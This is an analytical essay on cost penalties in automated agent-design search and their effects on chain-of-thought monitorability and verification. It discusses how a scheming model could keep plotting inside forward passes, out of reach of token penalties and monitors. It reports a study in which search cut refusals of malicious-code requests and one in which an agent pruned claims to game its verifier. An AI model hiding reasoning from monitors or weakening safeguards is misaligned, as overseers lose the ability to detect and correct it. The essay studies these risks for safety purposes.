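Some searches do contain a cost term that fades, but it guides the search without changing which designs count as good. *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much it will cost to finish testing each branch of a search tree. It subtracts this cost when choosing which branch to explore next, but records only the raw score. The bonus for exploring a neglected branch eventually exceeds any bounded cost, so a high predicted cost can delay the test of a design but can't rule it out. On HotpotQA, with equal search budgets, this method found workflows that scored 69.6% on the test questions, compared with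 68.0% without the cost term. SHIFT's tree search uses the architect's initial probability for each action, which it calls a prior. The prior's influence shrinks as the search revisits an action, but the cost penalty doesn't shrink because it is part of the predicted utility.

A prior must also be set before seeing the evidence. A scaffold's token cost is measured in the same runs as its score and can vary by question, so the scaffold has no single prior weight across all questions. Penalties for agents or tools are closer to a prior because they don't depend on a run.

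Averaging over tasks can also change which design the penalty favors. Suppose one scaffold uses 1,000 tokens on 99 questions and 100,000 on the hundredth, while another uses 1,990 on every question. Both average 1,990 tokens, so a linear penalty is the same for each. SHIFT's penalty, calculated for each run and then averaged, is 0.040 for the first and 0.062 for the second. It is therefore lower for a scaffold that occasionally uses many more tokens than for one that spreads the same total evenly.

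### Part of the reward or an extra criterion

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity or speed could affect what training produces. They might matter only because they *contribute to reward*, as when a simpler goal frees up parameters that help with the tasks. Or they might be *extra criteria* that training selects for in addition to reward. Training could then prefer the simpler of two systems that earn the same reward, and sometimes even a simpler system that earns slightly less. Extra criteria include the *inductive biases* of a learning process, which are whatever besides the data makes it favor one solution over another.

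If "reward" means the task score, an explicit cost penalty is an extra criterion that decides between equally accurate designs and can make the search reject the more accurate one. If "reward" means the whole objective, U − λC, low cost contributes to it directly. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the two frames are dual perspectives on the same question, if the constants are right. This is true for a penalty in the search objective, since both descriptions refer to the same formula.

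Carlsmith isn't convinced that the distinction is irrelevant for training. He imagines a buyer who looks very hard for the cheapest house but also has other criteria that nobody understands well. Carlsmith would focus on price to predict which house the buyer will choose. The developer of a design search has an easier task, because the second criterion is written into the program. The developer can change λ, or set it to zero and rerun the search.

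Even with λ at zero, a search may favor small designs. They can score higher on the task, since a long-running scaffold may hit a time limit and fail, and an extra step can spoil a correct answer. The search procedure can also be biased toward them. AFlow makes at most 20 changes to an almost empty template, and SHIFT makes at most ten to a single agent, so neither can reach a very large scaffold unless its building blocks are large. These limits resemble the inductive biases that Carlsmith describes, and they apply with or without a cost penalty. Comparing the same search with and without the penalty therefore measures only what the penalty adds to the existing pressure for small designs.

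## Which computation the penalty charges for and which it leaves free

The speed argument against scheming concerns all of a system's computation, but a cost penalty in agent design search covers only what the program measures, usually tokens, seconds or parts. Some of an agent's computation changes none of these.

### Where an agent's computation happens

Every extra call adds tokens, and it also adds latency if later steps have to wait for it. A penalty on the number of agents can miss these extra calls, since a loop may call the same agent ten times.

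Messages between agents are also text, and the token count includes each one more than once. If a solver sends a 500-token draft to three critics, the executor writes the draft once and reads it three times, for a total of 2,000 tokens. Most of the added latency comes from writing the draft, because a model writes tokens one after another but can read a prompt largely in parallel.

Agents can also exchange hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally, instead of text. Shi and colleagues mention a method called LatentMAS that does this. A search that penalized only tokens would add little or no penalty for such an exchange, and a person couldn't read the hidden states. The design searches in the earlier sections work with agents that exchange text.

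Models now do much of their work in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text they write before answering. A token penalty covers this text if the program counts reasoning tokens as well as answer tokens. The number of agents and tools doesn't depend on how long the reasoning is, so a penalty on that number doesn't cover it.

A latency penalty does not count computation that runs alongside a slower step, such as the parallel checkers described earlier. A search that penalized only latency would not favor removing such a branch, whatever the executor was reasoning about there.

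Ordinary program code is the reverse case. An executor can write ten lines of Python that try a million combinations. The token penalty covers the ten lines and the printed result, but only a latency penalty covers the time spent running the code.

| Computation | Token charge | Latency charge | Charge per agent or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | Yes | If other steps wait for it | Only if it adds an agent or tool |
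| Message in text | Yes, for the writer and every reader | If other steps wait for it | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | If other steps wait for it | No |
| Parallel branch | Yes, in full | Only if it becomes the slowest | Yes, if it adds an agent |
| Program run by a tool | Only its code and output | If other steps wait for it | Once, for the tool |
| Extra work within a token | No | No, if every token takes the same time | No |

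The last row matters most for the speed argument. A typical language model produces each token with a *forward pass*, which takes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. For a given model and length of text, each pass takes about the same amount of computation, whatever the layers are calculating. An executor that writes a 300-token answer in six seconds can therefore also work out something unrelated to the task in its layers without using more tokens or time.

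A token penalty therefore combines the two kinds of speed prior that alignment researchers distinguish. It penalizes the number of forward passes, like an average-case speed prior. Within each pass it works like a max speed prior, because the model's computation is capped at a fixed amount and using less doesn't reduce the penalty.

Developers would have to change the model to penalize computation within a forward pass. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. This would leave less computation available in the hidden layers, and the expected result is more reasoning in text, where people can read it. A token penalty does almost the opposite, because it penalizes text but not computation in the hidden layers.

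### Which plotting a penalty can reach

A token penalty would count a schemer's reasoning only to the extent that the model has to write it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that long reasoning in which each step depends on the last has to pass through the written chain of thought, because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. A detailed plan to plant a flaw in a large program and keep it hidden would probably need text, and perhaps extra calls, but applying a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" might need neither.

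The penalty on written plotting may also be tiny. With the token penalty that Sagar and colleagues use for general-assistant tasks, adding 1,000 tokens to a run that already uses 100,000 raises the penalty by about 0.0003. Under their reward formula, this is equivalent to about 0.02 percentage points of success probability, so one more correct answer in 5,000 questions would offset it.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether the search can change the executor model. If the executor is fixed, the penalty can't change its goals, but it can favor a scaffold that gives it less space to write. A model that needs that space to plot would then plot less, though it could plot again in a scaffold with more space. If the search can also change the executor, the penalty puts a model that writes out its plotting at a disadvantage to an otherwise identical one that doesn't, but it doesn't disadvantage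 a model that does the same plotting within its forward passes.

The penalty is the same for 200 tokens of scheming as for 200 tokens in which the executor considers whether a request could hurt someone. If the benchmark doesn't score harm, both passages increase the penalty without raising the score, so the penalty equally favors scaffolds that avoid either one.

### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

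If a penalty shortens the text, more of the answer has to come from computation that nobody can read. *Monitorability* is how well an observer, often another language model, can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning or actions. Three recent studies provide evidence on how monitorability changes with the amount of written reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability* introduces tests of whether a monitor can detect the influence of a changed input, the process behind an answer, or a property of the outcome. Monitors given the chain of thought did better than those given only actions. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable than shorter ones.

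The study also found that, at the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasons at greater length could be more monitorable than a larger one that reasons less, but it used more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them also helped, as did giving a weak monitor more computation to judge a strong agent. All of these methods use extra tokens. A cost penalty would count the tokens used by the follow-up questions or the monitor if they were part of the scaffold, but not those used by a monitor that the developer ran separately.

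### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

The second study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models. As stand-ins for monitorability, it measures how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

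Lower perplexity in the base model was associated with better unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved it. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of unseen text, and a *base model* has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent.

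The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and adds that architecture may strengthen it. One example is the *looped transformer*, which runs text through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly built this way, and The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. More loops give a model more computation per token without raising the token penalty. A latency penalty would rise with the extra time, but if every token gets the same number of loops, the penalty wouldn't depend on what the model used them for.

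In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute likewise reports, from its testing of models before release, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

The finding matters here because the more a model can work out within its forward passes, the more reasoning of every kind, including plotting, it can do without adding to the penalized token count. None of this is evidence that cost penalties in design search move reasoning out of text. Perplexity falls because developers pretrain better models, which they would do even without token penalties.

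### What compression removed and what training restored

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure to shorten a model's reasoning makes that reasoning less monitorable. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for 200 steps on difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The reward included a length penalty that depended on the answer being correct.

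Another language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a low rating on either scale lowers the score.

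| Test questions | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

Monitorability fell on all three, although the compression training used only science questions. The losses were small compared with the savings in text. On GPQA-Diamond, the average chain of thought shrank by two thirds, from 71 sentences to 24, while the monitorability score fell by 8%. Much of the removed text must have added little for a reader, at least by the judge's standard.

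A lower coverage score means the text leaves out steps a reader would need. The model might have carried out those steps in its layers, recalled the answer, or guessed. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the experiment shows more clearly that visible reasoning was lost than that it moved into the network. The experiment also didn't test whether the compressed model hid any misbehavior.

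Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows it. For question x, the program samples several pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for a pair is

r = (1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′))]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives output o after z. The average runs over all the chains of thought z′ sampled for that question, including z itself.

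Suppose an answer is one token long, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain of thought the model wrote doesn't help predict the answer.

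The program caps the reward once a chain of thought is in the most informative quarter. A second term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without this term, the model could raise the reward by giving words meanings that no reader would understand.

When this training started from the model after 200 steps of compression and used the looser of two limits on such changes, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. This implies that the score rose from 3.48 to about 3.66. The training recovered 42% of the loss and kept 82% of the savings on the professional-knowledge questions, and it recovered 24% and kept 73% on competition mathematics. Accuracy on the last two sets held steady or improved.

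In a separate experiment, the same kind of training helped monitors predict actual behavior. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had not compressed, using three sets of harmful requests. On one set, HarmBench, a monitor based on GPT-4.1-nano had to predict from part of the reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

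The repair works partly by making the model write more. On the science questions, the repaired model's reasoning averaged 35 sentences, up from 24. When the same training started from the uncompressed model, the average rose from 71 sentences to 115. A developer who also penalized tokens would be working against this increase, and Anwar and colleagues leave open how far monitorability and concise reasoning are compatible. They also note that they damaged their models on purpose, so the method may help less with failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

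### A search that leaves the model alone

The compression experiment changed the model's weights. Every training step made short reasoning more likely, and the model also reasoned more briefly on other subjects. A design search with a fixed executor leaves the executor's weights unchanged. It may select a prompt for brief answers, but the executor reasons at its former length once that prompt is removed.

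Training can also change reasoning text in ways that a search over scaffolds cannot. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier work was inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning damages monitorability. Some models learned to obscure their reasoning, while others stayed legible under pressure. Because results are mixed even for training, the compression experiment is a poor basis for predicting what happens when the weights never change.

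A penalized search can still reduce what a monitor gets to read, but it is limited by what the executor can already do without writing. Written reasoning would disappear first on the questions where the executor needs it least. Suppose a brief prompt saves 900 tokens per question, and accuracy stays at 98% on easy questions but drops from 70% to 40% on hard ones. A search that designs a scaffold for each question would use the brief prompt for the easy questions and, for most values of λ, keep the long reasoning for the hard ones.

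The boundary between penalized and unpenalized computation moves when a developer replaces the executor. If OpenAI is right about perplexity, a newer model will answer more questions correctly with little text. Rerunning the same search with the same λ could then yield scaffolds with less visible reasoning, even though the search doesn't change any model's weights.

### Fewer tokens from a larger model

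A search that can choose the executor can also save tokens by switching to a larger model. Shi and colleagues cite two systems with this kind of choice. GraphPlanner picks a model and a role for each step, and R2-Router picks a model and an output length limit for each question.

Whether the penalty counts tokens or money can change which model it favors. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens performs about 160 trillion operations. One with 80 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens performs about 320 trillion. A penalty on tokens is five times as large for the smaller model, even though that model does half as much computation. If each of the larger model's tokens costs ten times as much, a penalty on price is twice as large for the larger model, which matches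 the difference in computation. Sagar and colleagues penalize tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues penalize dollar cost. Prices follow computation only loosely, however, because providers also set them for commercial reasons.

Larger models don't always need fewer tokens. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models of different sizes from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on four types of arithmetic and algorithmic problem. The larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing returns. Output length grew as a power of problem size, and that relationship didn't vary systematically with model size. One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained the whole family on reasoning text from a single larger model, so they may all have learned to match the length of that text.

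This is consistent with the comparison in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Even if a larger model writes just as much by default, a developer can often set it to reason less and still match a smaller model's accuracy. A token penalty would favor the larger model at that setting, which, by that study's results, may be less monitorable than the smaller model at the same accuracy.

### Fewer parts to inspect

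A smaller scaffold could nonetheless be easier to oversee. One of the designs that Hu and colleagues found makes 21 calls per question, so someone reviewing 100 answers would have to read 2,100 calls, compared with 100 for a single-call design. The number of channels between agents also grows faster than the number of agents. Two agents that can write to each other have two channels, one in each direction, while five such agents have 20.

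Some of this traffic seems unnecessary. Shi and colleagues describe AgentPrune, which removes redundant messages, and AgentDropout, which also removes redundant agents. If three critics make the same comment, a monitor loses little information when two of the critics are removed. It may even do better, because with a fixed compute budget it can use more computation on each remaining message.

Longer reasoning within a call can be diluted in a similar way. Anwar and colleagues looked for *consequential spans*, passages that noticeably change the probability of the model's final answer. After they trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for monitorability, its average chain of thought on ethical judgments grew from 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains with at least one consequential span rose only from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error, and the frequency of such spans in the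 text fell from 7.3% to 4.3%.

How much a monitor loses when a scaffold shrinks therefore depends on what the removed messages contained. In the spreadsheet example, the checker's message records that the solver's total was 190 and that the column adds up to 200. A single call that returned 190 with no working would be quick to read but would not reveal the mistake.

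## When a cost penalty removes verification from a design

Take two scaffolds that differ only in a verifier, and a search that subtracts λ times cost from the task score. The scaffold with the verifier has the higher total if

score that the verifier adds > λ · cost that the verifier adds

The search keeps the verifier when this holds and drops it otherwise. The left side depends on how often the executor is wrong and on what the benchmark counts as wrong, so one search can keep a verifier that another drops.

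### How much a check has to add

Let a be the share of tasks that the scaffold gets right without the verifier. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the verifier repairs, and f the share of right answers that it spoils through false alarms. The verifier then changes accuracy by

(1 − a) · r − a · f

Suppose a verifier repairs half of all errors, raises no false alarms and incurs a score penalty of 0.06. If the scaffold is right 60% of the time without it, the verifier raises accuracy by 0.20, and the search keeps it. If the scaffold is already right 98% of the time, the gain is only 0.01, and the search drops it. The gain equals the penalty at 88%, where repairing half of the 12% of answers that are wrong adds 0.06.

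Dropping the check lowers accuracy by only one point, from 99% to 98%, but it doubles the number of wrong answers from 10 to 20 per 1,000. Each wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount, however much it harms the user.

A better executor can therefore lead the search to drop the verifier even if λ stays the same. If a new model raises accuracy without the verifier from 80% to 90%, the verifier's gain falls from 0.10 to 0.05, which is less than its cost penalty. The new model may also be better at checking, but the verifier would have to repair 60% of errors instead of 50% to break even.

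False alarms lower the threshold. If the verifier also turns 2% of right answers wrong, it breaks even at a base accuracy of about 85%. Above about 96%, it makes more answers wrong than it corrects, so a search would drop it even with no cost penalty (λ = 0).

Some checks lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on AFlow, tested Self-Refine, a hand-made scaffold in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer up to three times. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, it did worse than a single plain call on four of six benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics it scored 89.6%, against 92.7% for the plain call. If the revisions repaired half of the errors, they must also have made about 7% of the right answers wrong. Sagar and colleagues found a larger loss with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Self-Refine scored 86.3% and a single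 call 93.6%.

AFlow's best scaffold for MBPP uses a different kind of check. It writes three solutions, selects one and runs it on a test case. The program calls the executor again only if the test fails, so a test that passes uses no tokens. A critic, by contrast, has to read every answer, including the right ones. The average cost of a check is

cost of checking + share of answers flagged · cost of a repair

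and for a test run the first term is close to zero in tokens, though it still takes time. A token penalty should therefore remove critics before it removes test runs.

When a check takes place also affects its penalty. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares instructions the agent receives before starting, checkpoints during the work, a gate when the agent tries to finish, and a review by a critic with a fresh context. A per-agent penalty applies only to the critic. The critic sees either the agent's changes alone or the changes and a full record of how the agent worked. If the changes take 3,000 tokens and the record takes 100,000, a token penalty strongly favors showing the critic only the changes. The record might show that the agent opened files it had no permission to read, but noticing this doesn't raise the score on a benchmark that grades only the finished work.

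### Failures that the score misses

Suppose a verifier checks whether answers reveal private data, and the benchmark scores only whether they are correct. The verifier adds nothing to the score, so the search drops it at any positive λ. At λ = 0, the scaffolds with and without the verifier tie, and the search keeps the verifier only by chance. If the verifier sometimes blocks a correct answer, the search will drop it even at λ = 0.

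A benchmark can also penalize a failure that few of its tasks trigger. If the failure occurs in 1 task per 1,000, the chance that 100 search tasks include no example is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Without an example, a check against the failure doesn't raise the score. The search would need about 3,000 tasks for the failure to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once, but Meta Agent Search used 128 in most subject areas.

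AFlow's choice of validation questions makes rare failures even harder to find. Before the search begins, AFlow runs the almost empty starting template five times on the validation data and keeps the questions whose scores vary most. A question that the executor gets right 999 times in 1,000 will almost always pass all five runs, so the filter tends to remove it. The filter probably has the opposite effect for ordinary errors. Because it removes questions that the executor always gets right, a check may look more useful during the search than it will be later.

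Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how an AFlow search affected an agent's refusal of harmful requests, a safeguard that the search's benchmark didn't score. They began with a scaffold that makes a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and let AFlow improve it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks. They then gave the original and improved scaffolds 160 requests for malicious code. The original refused 58 (36.3%), and the improved one refused 9 (5.6%). The share of requests for which the agent produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

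A cost penalty didn't cause this drop. AFlow ranks designs by task score alone, and Shao and colleagues followed its standard procedure. The search also made the scaffold larger. The improved version writes three solutions and picks one, so a cost penalty would have counted against the change and might have preserved the refusals. The original scaffold had no verifier for the search to remove. The refusals came from the executor, and the new scaffold made them less likely to reach the user.

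Shao and colleagues attribute the change to the selection step, which can favor a more detailed solution even when it is more harmful. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate this. A rough calculation fits their explanation. If each of the three drafts independently had a 0.363 probability of being a refusal, and the selection step always preferred code to a refusal, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the requests. But the drafts were probably far from independent, because the model ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated drafts similar. The search may also have changed the prompts in ways that made refusals less likely. Testing the new prompts without the selection step would help separate these explanations.

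Telling the selection step to consider safety raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%. The experiment covers one executor and one improved scaffold, but it shows that a search can weaken a safeguard that isn't scored, even without a cost penalty. A low refusal rate in a design found under a cost penalty would therefore be weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

### Applying the rule to SHIFT

SHIFT, by Sagar and colleagues, designs a scaffold for each question. Before penalties, it gives a full success 0.75 more utility than a failure. Each extra agent lowers utility by 0.0057. By default, a new verifier also gets Python execution and a calculator, which together lower utility by another 0.0167 if the scaffold doesn't already have them. To offset these penalties, the verifier must raise the success rate by (0.0057 + 0.0167)/0.75, or about 3 percentage points, not counting the penalties for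 tokens and time. If another agent already has both tools, the tool penalty doesn't apply and the required gain falls to about 0.8 points.

Suppose a run on grade-school mathematics uses 2,000 tokens and takes 5 seconds, and adding a verifier doubles both. Under SHIFT's formula, the extra tokens offset another 0.6 points of accuracy and the extra time another 0.8. If the verifier needs new tools, it would have to add about 4.3 points of accuracy in all to offset the penalties. A plain call to Gemini 3.5 Flash already answers 97.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, so even a perfect verifier could add only 2.3 points. If the design already had the tools, the verifier would still have to correct about nine in ten errors.

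SHIFT guarantees that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, but it doesn't guarantee this for averages over many runs, so adding a verifier can lower a scaffold's average score even when it raises accuracy. For example, if a verifier with new tools raises the success rate from 95% to 97%, average utility rises by 0.015, but the penalties for the added agent and tools subtract 0.022. The scaffold therefore scores higher on average without the verifier.

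MaAS, the supernet method of Zhang and colleagues, requires a much smaller accuracy gain from a verifier. Suppose it samples four scaffolds for a question, all of which answer correctly about 90% of the time, and two of them contain a verifier that doubles their cost. At λ = 0.01, the largest value in the main experiments, the two scaffolds with the verifier get the larger weights if it adds only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. At λ = 0.001, the required gain is less than 0.1 points.

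Sagar and colleagues report several results relevant to whether SHIFT keeps its checks. The table compares training runs that used one agent with those that used at least four. It also gives the share of scaffolds with a critic in the fourth and final training round, and how much that share had changed since the first.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, four or more | Change in utility | Critics at the end | Change |
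|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.2% | 98.4% | −0.09 | 66% | −1 point |
| MBPP | 94.1% | 99.0% | −0.02 | 68% | +8 points |
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 84.3% | −0.03 | 82% | +22 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | 55.3% | 82.8% | +0.13 | 88% | +10 points |
| GAIA | 40.0% | 73.9% | +0.17 | 79% | +16 points |
| OfficeQA | 9.4% | 59.3% | +0.27 | 73% | +15 points |

Critics became more common on five of the six benchmarks despite the charges, and declined slightly on GSM8K, where there are few errors to repair. Training could remove agents. Researchers, which incur the same agent charge as critics and get the same tool by default, ended up in at most 2% of scaffolds on MBPP, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA.

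This evidence is incomplete because the figures leave out the agents that SHIFT calls verifiers, which run code to test an answer. The figures also come from training, when the program deliberately tries some scaffolds that it wouldn't choose in use. When SHIFT picks the candidate with the highest predicted utility, it answers almost every question in GSM8K and MBPP with one or two agents. At most one of them can be a separate checker, though a single agent may still check its work in its own reasoning. On each benchmark, accuracy was half a point lower than in the search mode, and token cost was about a tenth as high. On OfficeQA, the same selection method used a single agent for many questions and scored 39.0%, against 59.3% for the search mode.

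The gains from larger scaffolds don't show how much their verifiers contributed, because those scaffolds could also contain planners and additional tools. On OfficeQA the groups were small, with 59 runs of larger scaffolds and 32 of single agents, and the search chose which scaffolds to run. Measuring a verifier's contribution would require running the same scaffold with and without it on the same questions.

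A search also has more trouble adding a verifier than keeping one. In SHIFT, adding a verifier and adding the loop that sends its objections back for revision are separate actions. Adding the verifier incurs the penalties for the agent and its tools, but much of the benefit may arrive only when the loop is added. SHIFT's value-greedy mode looks only one action ahead, so it could reject a verifier that would be worth its penalty as part of a loop. This may help explain why that mode did badly on both OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench. On SpreadsheetBench it scored 58.6%, against 87.8% for the search mode, while on GSM8K the two modes were almost equal. Missing planners or tools could also explain this pattern.

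### Direct comparisons with and without verifiers

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without a verifier that scores several possible actions at every step. The agent alone resolved 75.5% of its tasks. With three candidate actions per step, it resolved 76.2% at 2.16 times the cost, and with five, 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. The extra cost includes both generating and checking the candidates. By the rule, a search would drop the three-candidate version if it penalized the cost of one run without the verifier by more than 0.7/1.16, or about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

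The verifier also reduced the average number of steps from 46.4 to 38.2 with three candidates and to 35.9 with five. A penalty on steps would therefore favor this verifier, while a penalty on total cost would count against it. In another version, the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was instructed to vary them. That version resolved only about 70% of the tasks, so a search would reject it even without a penalty.

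*A3D* (2026), which presents a system of agents for designing hardware accelerators, reports that the cost per successful design was lowest, at $5.43, for a configuration with several agents and tools, and rose to $7.58 with a verifier loop. A search that minimized cost per success would drop the loop. But dividing the cost of a trial by the success rate gives the expected cost of retrying until a design succeeds, which assumes that someone can recognize a success. A developer who removes the verifier on this basis may still need another way to tell whether a design succeeded.

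In three phases of A3D's workflow, the verifier never rejected anything. By the rule, those checks added nothing to the score, and any penalty would remove them. They may still protect against rare failures. For example, if a check finds no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. A3D's final design keeps verification loops alongside its tools and division of labor.

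Neither comparison both varies a cost penalty and records which parts the search keeps. Zhang and colleagues come closer by training MaAS with and without the cost term. They report accuracy and cost, but not how often each version used operators that check or revise an answer, so their comparison doesn't show whether the penalty removed verification.

### Rewarding an agent for passing its verifier

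Some searches add points when a design passes a check. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested what happens when a developer increases this reward. Their agent designs small machine-learning systems. It picks the input features, the type of model and the settings, and gives reasons for its choices. The verifier tests each reason by reversing it. If the agent says that a feature is important, for example, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. The search maximizes

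accuracy + w · verifier score

where w is the weight on the verifier and, in the basic formula, the verifier score is the average loss over all the agent's claims. The objective contains no cost penalty, and the verifier judges the agent's reasons instead of repairing its mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether cost pressure removes checks. It concerns the side effects of one way a developer might try to protect them.

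Lee and colleagues first asked whether the verifier influenced the search. They define the *pressure ratio* as the average of w times the verifier score, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among the designs tried. In their original system it was between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six tasks, so the verifier had little effect on the objective. One reason was an *accuracy gate* that reduced w for less accurate designs. On a credit-scoring task, the gate cut the average w from 0.088 to 0.030. A similar measurement would be useful for cost penalties, because the effect of a given λ on a search depends on how much λ times cost varies among designs compared with how much the score varies.

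Lee and colleagues then removed the gate and varied the weight w from 0 to 20. The verifier clearly mattered at the higher weights. The final design differed from the one that accuracy alone would have selected in 33% of runs at w = 0.12, 78% at w = 5 and 72% at w = 20. At w = 20, some of the chosen designs had validation accuracy up to 19 points lower than the design that accuracy alone would have selected.

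A strong reward for passing could encourage an agent to make fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight claims, and reversing either of two of them lowers accuracy by 0.04 while reversing any of the others has no effect. The average drop is then 0.01. If the agent states only the two useful claims, the average rises to 0.04 although the design hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the search led to this strategy, even at the highest weights. When they explained the scoring to the agent and told it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. They attribute the negative result mostly to the setup, because the feedback never included the number of claims and each search lasted fewer than 40 rounds.

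When the agent could consult the verifier before committing to its reasons, it made fewer claims on four of the six tasks, and a larger share of those claims passed. On the credit-scoring task, the pass rate rose from 40% to 50%, but the verifier score on data held back from the search fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have missed this decline. Part of it may come from special scoring rules for designs with few features, and most of the changes in the number of claims and pass rates on the other tasks were within the variation between identical runs.

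### Changing the objective to protect checks

An accuracy floor protects a verifier only if the scaffold can't meet the floor without it. In the earlier example, where the verifier raises accuracy from 98% to 99%, a floor of 99% would keep it unless the search found another way to gain that point, while a floor of 97% would allow the search to remove it. The search also has to measure accuracy precisely enough to detect the verifier's effect. With 100 tasks and a true accuracy of 98%, the standard error is 1.4 points, larger than the one point the verifier adds. A floor on ordinary accuracy also doesn't protect a check on private data if the benchmark doesn't score that check.

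Unlike a penalty, a limit on cost doesn't lower a design's score for adding a verifier, as long as the design stays within the limit. The search can then keep any check that improves accuracy. If the limit is tight, the search has to choose between a verifier and other uses of the money. Whether a design keeps its verifier also depends on how the designer models verification. Yang and Zhu give the reliability of a feedback loop as (ρ₁ρ₂)^K when both agents have to be right in each of K rounds, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their chances of being right. If both chances are 95%, reliability is 90% after one round and 81% after two. A designer who used this formula for a solver and a verifier would remove the loop even if it were free, because the formula leaves out the possibility that the verifier corrects the solver's mistake.

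Exempting checks from the penalty would remove one reason to drop them. If SHIFT's exemption for required tools also covered a verifier and its tools, the 3-point requirement would no longer apply to them, but the penalties for tokens and time would. How a developer defines cost can have a similar effect. In Yang and Zhu's model, the user pays only for output tokens, so a checker that reads a long draft and writes one word costs very little, and a conventional program that checks the answer uses no tokens.

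An exemption can also create a loophole. If anything labeled a verifier is exempt from the penalty, the search can leave the draft empty and have the verifier solve the task. An exemption also doesn't reward keeping a check whose benefit the search doesn't measure. The developer could make such a check a fixed part of every design. This would be easy in SHIFT, whose actions can add parts to the starting scaffold but not remove them. AFlow would need an explicit rule, because its proposer can delete steps. A search that can rewrite prompts might still weaken a required verifier until it approves everything.

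The most direct remedy is to score the failures that the check is meant to prevent. In the original example, the verifier repairs half of the failures and incurs a penalty of 0.06. If such a failure occurs in 1 task per 1,000, the verifier raises the net score only if each failure is weighted as more than 120 ordinary errors, since 0.001 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.06. A heavy weight would rarely help with a search set of 100 tasks, which will usually contain no such failure. The developer could instead add tasks designed to cause it. With the ordinary weight, the failure would have to occur in more than 12% of the search tasks for the search to keep the verifier.

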